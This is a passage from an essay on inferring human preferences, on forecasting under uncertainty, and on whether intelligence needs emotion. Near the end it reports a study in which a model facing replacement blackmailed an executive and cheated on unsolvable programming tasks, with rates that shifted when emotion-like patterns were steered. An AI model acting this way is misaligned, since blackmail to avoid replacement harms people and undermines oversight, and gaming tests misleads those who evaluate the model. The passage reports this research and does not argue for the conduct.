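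Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the strange explanations are close to the shortest possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjectured that the sensible explanation is longer, partly because people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds. The conjecture could be wrong, because if brains have separate machinery for wanting and for planning, the shortest description of Lena's behaviour might include both. Even then, reversing every want, and making the planner pursue the reversed wants as badly as it pursued the originals well, gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program, so the assistant can't use simplicity to work out whether Lena wants something or its exact opposite.

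This result supports the popular argument less than it seems to. The difficulty arises because the observer doesn't know how rational Lena is. It doesn't depend on unpredictability, since the observer can predict everything she does. Nor does it require her to be irrational, since a perfectly rational person's behaviour also fits the opposite aims pursued as badly as possible. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

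### What people assume about each other

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They called these assumptions normative and compared the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They concluded that a machine needs some such assumptions too, and hoped that a few modest ones would be enough.

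Evidence about how someone decides can also help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

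*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a program could infer what people want using modest assumptions about their biases. The study simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids in which some squares were good and others bad. Some of the people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve kinds also chose with some randomness. The program observed their moves, inferred which squares they valued, and planned its own route. Its score was the reward that route earned, judged by the simulated person's true values, as a share of the best possible reward.

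| How the program treated errors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people make none | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned them, starting from the assumption that people are roughly rational | 86.4% |
| Learned them from tasks where it knew the person's aims | 89.5% |
| Learned them with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what you would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without help, the program could predict people's moves fairly well but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Giving it a rough initial assumption that people are rational was enough to fix this. All the learning programs relied on each person making the same kinds of errors from one grid to the next. That is a strong assumption about real people, who may be rash with money and timid about their health.

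Learning people's errors also introduced imprecision, because Shah and colleagues used a neural network to imitate people's planning. When the person was perfectly rational, a program that planned exactly scored 98.1%, while the learning programs scored in the high eighties. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the errors, at least with the networks of 2019.

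### How mistakes can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality* that an observer who knows how a person errs can sometimes learn more about that person's aims than if the person were perfectly rational.

Take a traveller who prefers window seats to aisle seats at the same price. If she is perfectly rational, she picks the window every time, whether she values it slightly more or enormously more. An assistant learns which seat she prefers but not how much she would pay for it. Now suppose she follows the noisy-choice formula and picks the window 73% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

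β · (value of window − value of aisle) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is 1, the window is worth one unit more to her. If the gap were two units, she would have chosen it 88% of the time, and if it were three, 95%. How often she lapses shows how strong her preference is, because she lapses less often when more is at stake.

However, the assistant needs a value for β. If β is 2, the same 73% means a gap of only half a unit. Without β, it can still compare preferences, as long as she is equally reliable in both choices. If she also picks a direct flight over a connecting one 88% of the time, she cares about twice as much about the direct flight as about the window. The estimate also requires many observations. Even after 100 choices, 73 of them for the window, the 95% range for the figure of 1 would be about 0.6 to 1.5.

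A perfectly rational traveller could reveal just as much if prices varied, because the assistant could note the price at which she switched to the aisle seat. Noisy choices reveal more when the observer can't vary the options.

Other errors can help in the same way, by making people with different aims behave differently. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and gave her one of four levels of concern for speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her level. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. An observer who knew how far ahead she planned typically assigned her true level a probability of 50% if she planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, if she planned seven.

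Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Given enough observations, seven of them, at some strength, allowed better inference of what a person wants than perfect rationality did, though many other strengths made inference worse. The exception was a simplified version of prospect theory. The people were all simulated, because checking the inferences requires an independent record of what people want, and nobody has one for real people. So the results show that irrationality can help inference, but not how often it does.

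### The wrong theory of error

An observer who misunderstands someone's errors can end up with a worse estimate of what he wants than if she had ignored his behaviour. For example, a man might walk to a small prize nearby because he never looks far enough ahead to notice a large one. An observer who thinks he is noisily rational (rational apart from random errors) will conclude that he values the small prize nearly as much as the large one, or more. Each further walk makes her more confident. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating systematically biased people as noisily rational could give worse estimates than keeping the initial guess.

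Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She has underestimated the work, as people often do. But an assistant that attributed her lateness to an excessive preference for immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and could then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

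An observer may not need a perfect theory of human error to infer what people want. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less damage than overlooking short-sightedness altogether.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small mistake about how people choose can, in principle, cause a large mistake about what they want. They constructed hypothetical cases in which a person behaved almost exactly as an observer expected but had very different aims from those the observer inferred. These cases are contrived because they make the person unusually likely to take precisely the actions the observer recorded.

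Hong and colleagues then proved a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their aims. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. If θ stands for the numbers that describe a person's true aims and θ̂ for the observer's estimate of them, then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

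where D measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from the observer's model, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on aims. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by about 29%. The condition is fairly natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had travelled far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would probably misjudge where the pad was. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then changed the observer's model of them step by step from an expert towards this network. The estimate of the pad's position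 improved as the model became more human. But this was an easy case, because the observer knew everything about the game except the pad's position, which was a single number.

The two groups' findings are compatible. Hong and colleagues' limit allows large errors when the observer's model is badly wrong, and a model that treats a short-sighted person as merely noisy can be that wrong.

### Asking for reasons

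Machines can also infer people's goals from plans that fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers people's goals while they are still acting. It models people as planners who look a short way ahead, act, and then plan again, much as Simon described. The program can therefore recognize that a person who walks into a dead end may still be heading for the exit.

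People also explain themselves, and language models let machines use those explanations. Liu and colleagues mention work from 2023 and 2024 that used such models to infer people's aims from their words and actions together. Suppose an assistant gives equal odds to Lena wanting to get up at six and wanting to sleep until seven. Her mornings fit both equally well, so the odds stay even. Then she tells a friend that she has overslept again. If she would say this with a probability of 60% in the first case and 10% in the second, the chance that she wants to get up at six rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

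Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. The 60% and 10% are assumptions about how people talk, which an assistant couldn't derive from Lena's behaviour alone. It could estimate them from the many written accounts of people explaining what they and others meant to do, if its developers were willing to assume that those accounts are mostly true. Some aren't, because people sometimes choose first and find a reason afterwards. A language model may also learn to read too much rationality into other people's choices, as GPT-4o did in Liu and colleagues' tests. It might then wrongly conclude that Lena likes being woken at six so that she can go back to sleep.

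## Do unpredictable social outcomes hold machines back more than people?

Suppose an assistant knows exactly what Lena wants, and she asks whether she will still have her job in five years. The answer depends on her employer, her health, the economy and the decisions of strangers. Outcomes like this can be hard to predict even if everyone involved behaves sensibly. Gigerenzer thinks machines also lose their advantage over people in predicting them.

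Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, stated in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He takes the idea of uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight. In a situation of risk, such as a lottery, a person can list every possible outcome and its probability. Under uncertainty, the list is incomplete or changes unexpectedly. Gigerenzer counts chess and Go as well-defined and stable. His examples of uncertain situations include the 2008 financial crisis and Donald Trump's 2016 election victory, neither of which big data predicted.

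The reasoning behind the principle is sound, because old data helps a forecaster when conditions are stable but misleads when they change. Suppose flu normally accounts for 2% of visits to the doctor, and the share jumps to 4% and stays there. A forecaster who averages the last ten weeks will predict 2.2% after the first bad week and will take ten weeks to catch up. One who repeats the latest figure will predict 4% straight away. But if the true share is constant and the figures vary only at random, forecasters who repeat the latest figure also repeat its random error, and their typical error is about 35% larger than that of the forecaster who averages.

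### Google's flu forecasts

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers searched through 50 million queries, chose 45 variables and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. In its first test, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

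Then swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. The system had learned that flu comes in winter, and it underestimated the outbreak for months. Google increased the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google revised the system twice more and closed it in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, a rule that needs no training. It predicts that this week's share of visits that are for flu will equal last week's, the latest the CDC has published. They tested the heuristic on every week from March 2007 to August 2015. They also tried a regression that multiplies the latest figure by one number and adds another, updating both numbers every week. The table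 gives the average error in percentage points, with the average error relative to the true figure in brackets.

| | Tested on final CDC figures | Tested on first published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest figure | 0.20 (9%) | 0.27 (13%) |
| Regression on the latest figure | About the same | 0.24 (12%) |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 (20%) | 0.42 (20%) |

The right-hand column is the fairer test because the CDC later revises its figures, and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. The simple rule still does clearly better. But simple rules can also do badly. Using the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73 points.

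Google's system and the simple rule differed in both the complexity of their methods and the information they used. For most of the time it ran, Google's system used only searches, while the simple rule started from last week's official count. Searches are a poor substitute for that count because people look up flu when it is in the news as well as when they have it. Other researchers had already found that Google's estimates could be combined with CDC data, and Gigerenzer objects to such hybrids because they are harder to understand. Google's system therefore failed partly because it lacked the official counts.

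Later tests support the principle over short periods. Gigerenzer describes one in which none of several machine-learning models predicted flu one or two weeks ahead better than using the latest figure as the forecast. At three or four weeks, a neural network did best. Another test compared fourteen models during the disruption of 2021 and 2022. The best was exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent weeks more weight.

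None of this gives people an advantage over machines. Repeating last week's number takes one line of code, and the flu study didn't include a human forecaster. Gigerenzer accepts this, and his "psychological AI" programme builds algorithms from rules that people use. In a summary of his work there, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development concludes that AI needs to combine such rules with machine learning.

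In a comparison of this sort that did include people, they did worse than a simple rule. American judges have to decide which defendants are likely to miss their court date, and Gigerenzer reports a rule for this that uses only age and earlier absences. Defendants aged 18 to 20 get 3 points, those in their twenties get 2, and those from 31 to 50 get 1. One earlier absence adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The threshold for requiring bail is 3.5, so the rule would release a 25-year-old with no absences (2 points) but require bail from one with a single absence (4 points). In a test on 165,000 criminal cases, the rule matched machine-learning models that used 64 facts about each defendant, and it outperformed the judges.

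Simple rules can also fail when the world changes. Allan Lichtman's method for predicting American presidential elections counts how many of a fixed list of statements are true. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise it for having predicted Trump's win in 2016, but in 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost.

### Predicting teenagers' lives

Gigerenzer also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, perhaps the best test of how well anyone can predict the course of a life from survey data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families repeatedly and, by the time the children were nine, had collected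 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

The organisers held back what happened when the children were fifteen. They asked teams to predict six outcomes, which were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training. Each team received the true answers for half the families to train on. The organisers then scored 160 teams on families whose answers nobody had seen, using

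R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who predicts the average for everyone scores 0.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average for every child, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% (to √0.8 of its original size), and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%.

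The organisers also ran a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many built with complex machine learning, did only slightly better than this regression. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team failed to predict when a child would do unexpectedly well at school.

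In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues went back to find out what the models had missed. They interviewed 40 of the families, including some whose children's grades had been far from the predictions. They also split the average squared error of a prediction f(X), based on information X, into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²].

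E[Y|X] is the average outcome among all children with the same information. The first part of the prediction error is the irreducible error, which sets the noise ceiling. The second is the learning error, which arises because a model trained on limited data doesn't estimate that average exactly.

Some of what sets children apart happens after the last interview at age nine, such as a parent's death when the child is twelve. The survey could have covered other things but didn't, such as a neighbour who helps with homework, and it measured still others badly. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

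The Challenge leaves open how low the ceiling is. About 2,100 training families is very few for a method that has to sort through nearly 13,000 variables, so learning error may account for some of the poor performance. The small gap between simple and complex models is consistent with either weak information or too little data for the complex models to perform at their best. The Challenge also didn't include a teacher or social worker who knew the children, and who might well have beaten every model by knowing about the neighbour.

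### A market for unknown songs

Extra information about individuals would not always help. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They had built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly divided the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

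The eight worlds produced different hits even though they had the same songs and the same mix of visitors, so quality and taste alone did not decide success. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th of 48 when visitors chose independently, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. A song in the top five by independent choice had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a world where people could see the counts. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers made the counts more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

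A social outcome can be unpredictable at the start and fairly predictable soon afterwards. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. A forecaster who knows this rule exactly still can't predict the winner at the start, because the first song's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. But if 70 of the first 100 listeners choose the first song, it has 71 of the 102 downloads, and its long-run share will probably end up within about five percentage points of 70%.

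The listeners in the experiment needn't have been irrational. Someone with limited time and 48 unfamiliar songs to choose from has good reason to try the ones that others liked. The unpredictability came from people paying attention to each other, rather than from the individual moods and mistakes cited in the popular argument. A talent scout who understood music perfectly would have faced the same uncertainty as a program.

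### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can influence the people they describe. A poll that puts a candidate ahead may win her votes from people who like to back a winner, or lose her votes from supporters who decide she no longer needs them. A forecast of an epidemic may prevent it by frightening people into staying at home. *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor's commentary on the flu study, mentions this "prophet dilemma". It seems to follow that a public forecast about people can never be reliable, because they will read it and react.

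A public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in the number she publishes.

Suppose a candidate's support will be

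S = 0.40 + 0.3P,

where P is the share of the vote that the pollster publicly predicts for her. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 0.40 + 0.15, or 55%, and the forecast is wrong. If he publishes 55%, she gets 56.5%. For the forecast to come true, S has to equal P, so

P = 0.40 + 0.3P,
0.7P = 0.40,
P ≈ 0.571.

If the pollster publishes about 57%, the candidate gets about 57%. The pollster can find this number without algebra if he can privately test forecasts on a good model of the voters. Starting from 50% and using each result as the next forecast gives 55%, 56.5%, 56.95% and so on, and each step removes 70% of the remaining error.

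The general result needs only that support lies between 0% and 100% and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting support up the side, the curve can't start below zero or end above 100%, so somewhere it must cross or touch the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The forecast at that point comes true, and such a point exists even if voters react perversely.

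If people's response to a published forecast jumps at some threshold, a correct forecast may not exist. For example, if a candidate gets 55% of the vote whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and 45% whenever it is higher because her supporters stay at home, every possible forecast is wrong. This is unlikely in a large electorate, since people don't all change their minds at the same number. There can also be more than one correct forecast. If savers withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" may come true once everybody believes it, so the forecaster partly chooses the outcome.

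Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, but they did not show how to find it. The forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, and elections are too infrequent to learn this by experiment. Human pollsters have the same difficulty as machines.

### AI against the best forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because such forecasts have a great deal of irreducible error and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. Kapoor had studied the limits of prediction in social science as a doctoral student. According to notes on an interview by the Carnegie Endowment, he and Narayanan found serious methodological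 flaws in research on predicting civil wars.

When they wrote this, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On yes-or-no questions, the score is roughly 100 times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

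| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.3 means 99.7% as much. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 93% of the time. Four of the ten individual professionals still finished above every bot. But in February Metaculus (2026) had not expected AI to overtake its professionals until around the middle of 2027, and the bots had nearly caught up by the summer.

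ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions are about where a series such as a stock price will go, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* mentions a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need ten to fifteen years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or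 two.

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions from 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But experiments show that teams beat individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specified teams. The objection applies less to the Metaculus comparison because its professionals answer current questions.

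Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 entrants as of August 2026 in a pseudonymous post, *The Copier Line*, and found none that reliably beat the price. One of Cassi's systems and the superforecaster median came closest. So the objection applies to the people too, and on these questions neither side has shown that it knows more than the market.

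People and AI systems competed directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers and how much oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

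The Cup is weaker evidence about the best people than the headline suggests, because the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter. It also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favors a program that can check the news on every question all day. This may make the Cup an unfair test of judgment, but constant checking is a real advantage in forecasting. A forecaster who works with an AI company wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now thinks people often use judgment to replace research they don't have time to do. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He still compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches.

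Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI has roughly matched the best people, and no contest has shown it to be meaningfully better than a strong human team. The contests test the prediction only approximately, because they mix politics with sport, health and prices. Their explanation, that people are already near the limit, is much less secure. If it were wrong, AI would eventually pull ahead instead of stopping at the human level, but the results would look the same in the first seasons after it caught up.

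Whether forecasts can be better than those of the best people is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a finding by a researcher named Reeves that prediction markets were only a few per cent more accurate than simple statistical models. This could mean that nearly everything predictable is easy to predict. But the simple model for a film's success included the number of screens that would show it, which separates a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film without any forecasting skill. The post concludes that ordinary improvements in forecasting are plausible but miraculous ones are unlikely.

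### When the ceiling is low for everyone

If anything, a low limit on how accurately outcomes can be predicted makes human-level performance easier to reach, because the best people can't predict much better than everybody else. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It was right about 65% of the time. Untrained people recruited online did about as well after reading a short description of each defendant, and so did a formula with two variables.

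A low ceiling on accuracy prevents a clear win. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. Their average squared errors are 0.24 and 0.25. The better forecaster will score worse whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and it would take about 380 such questions for her lead to reach two standard errors. A machine could be slightly better than every human at questions like these, and several seasons of a tournament might not show it.

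Apart from any extra evidence they see, people may keep an advantage on questions that the contests seldom include. Decision-makers want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did markedly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought in late 2026 that the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Almost nobody has tested people or AI systems on forecasts decades ahead.

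According to the same post, the best human and machine forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which works poorly when the past is a bad guide. Under Gigerenzer's principle, complex algorithms should do badly in this situation, but the human superforecasters underestimated AI progress too.

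## Does general intelligence need emotions or human shortcuts of its own?

So far, the argument has been that a machine must deal with human emotions and errors from outside. A second form of the argument holds that emotion and apparent irrationality are part of how general intelligence itself works. Roitblat hinted at this by linking jumping to conclusions with learning from a handful of examples. If so, a purely rational machine would lack something it needs, and more data about people wouldn't supply it.

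In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blames overconfident predictions about AI on four fallacies, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. Against this, she cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body's systems for perceiving, acting and feeling. She also describes a theory that emotions and the "irrational" biases of social life, usually regarded as obstacles to reason, are "key to what makes intelligence possible".

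Mitchell criticises a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips uses up the Earth to do it. She replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from emotion and culture. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell said that human learning relies on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. She thought it hasty to dismiss these as quirks of one species, since any general intelligence might need something like them.

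All of this evidence comes from humans, and it suggests that thought and emotion depend on each other in us. A mind with a different design might still be able to separate them. Mitchell lists how far the two can be separated as an open question. A person who lost emotion but kept everything else would provide a better test.

### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes such patients as having average intelligence and memory but making poor decisions in daily life, with little regard for the long term. The best known is a businessman whom Damasio called Elliot. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, he still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job and his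 savings and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents.

Damasio and his colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists as follows:

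| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured sweating through skin conductance. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review, the patients reacted to wins and losses after they happened but didn't come to react differently to good and bad decks before drawing a card. The patients still had some emotion, but Damasio concluded that they couldn't use past emotion as a warning. Under his somatic marker hypothesis, the brain links a situation to the bodily state that followed it before. This link, a gut feeling, steers the next choice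 before the person can explain why.

Critics have found other explanations for the results. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty, so players learn to like it and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early, and patients with this damage then did as well as healthy people, so their difficulty may have been unlearning a preference. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. If so, they didn't need a hunch to choose well. The payoffs also make the task a poor test of foresight. No single card from deck C causes a net loss, so someone who merely avoided losing cards would choose it without thinking about the long run.

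Machines can do the task too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a reworded version to 120 people and five language models from 2024 and 2025, and all five models outscored the people. The models learned from text written by people with emotions, so they are poor examples of reasoning without emotion. But four of them only approached the performance of two standard algorithms. One of these algorithms, which needs only a few lines of arithmetic and no body, picks the deck with the best average so far, apart from an occasional random draw.

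A game with four decks is much simpler than Elliot's life. Outside the laboratory nobody can keep an average for every option, so something has to indicate quickly which ones deserve attention. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described a similar patient, who took hours to choose his socks. He compared emotion to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. A chess player who has just lost a piece, for instance, can tell that she made a mistake without finishing the game. Sutskever thought evolution might have built something important like this into people, but he also said that a machine can do without a value function, "just more slowly". A post about the interview, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November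 2025 interview*, objects that the brain damage may have impaired the man's thinking directly, as well as his emotions.

### Emotion as an interrupt

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that machines would not think as people do, partly because human thinking begins in emotion and serves several motives at once. Simon (1967) responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* by working out what emotion does. He described the mind as a system that has many needs but can attend to only a few things at a time. It can put its goals in a queue and move on when it has achieved one, done well enough, run out of time or failed too often. But some things can't wait. A woman planning dinner as she crosses the road has to stop planning when a car comes round the corner.

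Simon concluded that such a system must also be able to watch for urgent events while it works on something else, and to drop its current task when one occurs. He identified this interrupt mechanism with much of what people call emotional behaviour. A loud noise, hunger or a worrying memory can trigger it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) built on the idea with a theory in which emotions arise from interruptions and conflicts among goals.

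Simon also used the mechanism to explain why dealing with people is so emotional. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings, so they cause the most interruptions. An experienced salesman feels less stress with customers because he has learned to predict them. On Simon's account, people are emotional partly because others are unpredictable, whereas the popular argument treats emotion as the cause of the unpredictability.

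This mechanism doesn't require feeling. Simon largely set feelings aside, and he pointed out that some programs of his day already had a simple interrupt. One program that modelled rote learning stopped its work when a new syllable appeared. A phone does much the same when it stops the music for an incoming call, and nobody thinks the phone has feelings. A machine with several goals needs a way to set priorities, and its designer has to decide how easily an event can interrupt it. If events interrupt it too easily, the machine never finishes anything, much like the people Simon described who face so many alarms that they can't respond sensibly to any of them.

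Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, set a higher standard for emotion, though they too deny that it requires a body or conscious feeling. In their view, emotion involves interpreting a situation and then temporarily reorganising the whole system in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and makes a person want to escape. They doubt that current language models undergo this kind of reorganisation.

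They were responding to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which reported patterns of activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. The researchers strengthened or weakened these patterns to see how the model's behavior changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. It tried blackmail 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross report that this rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Strengthening "desperate" also increased cheating on programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. But weakening "nervous" increased blackmail too, so a pattern that resembles an emotion can also act as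 a restraint. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels any of these emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross object that these patterns affect the model's output just as anything else in the conversation does, without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. If they are right, a model can do a great deal without emotion in their sense. If Anthropic's looser sense is the right one, models already have a version of emotion, acquired from human text. Either way, the results don't identify an emotional capacity that only people can have.

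### When ignoring information helps

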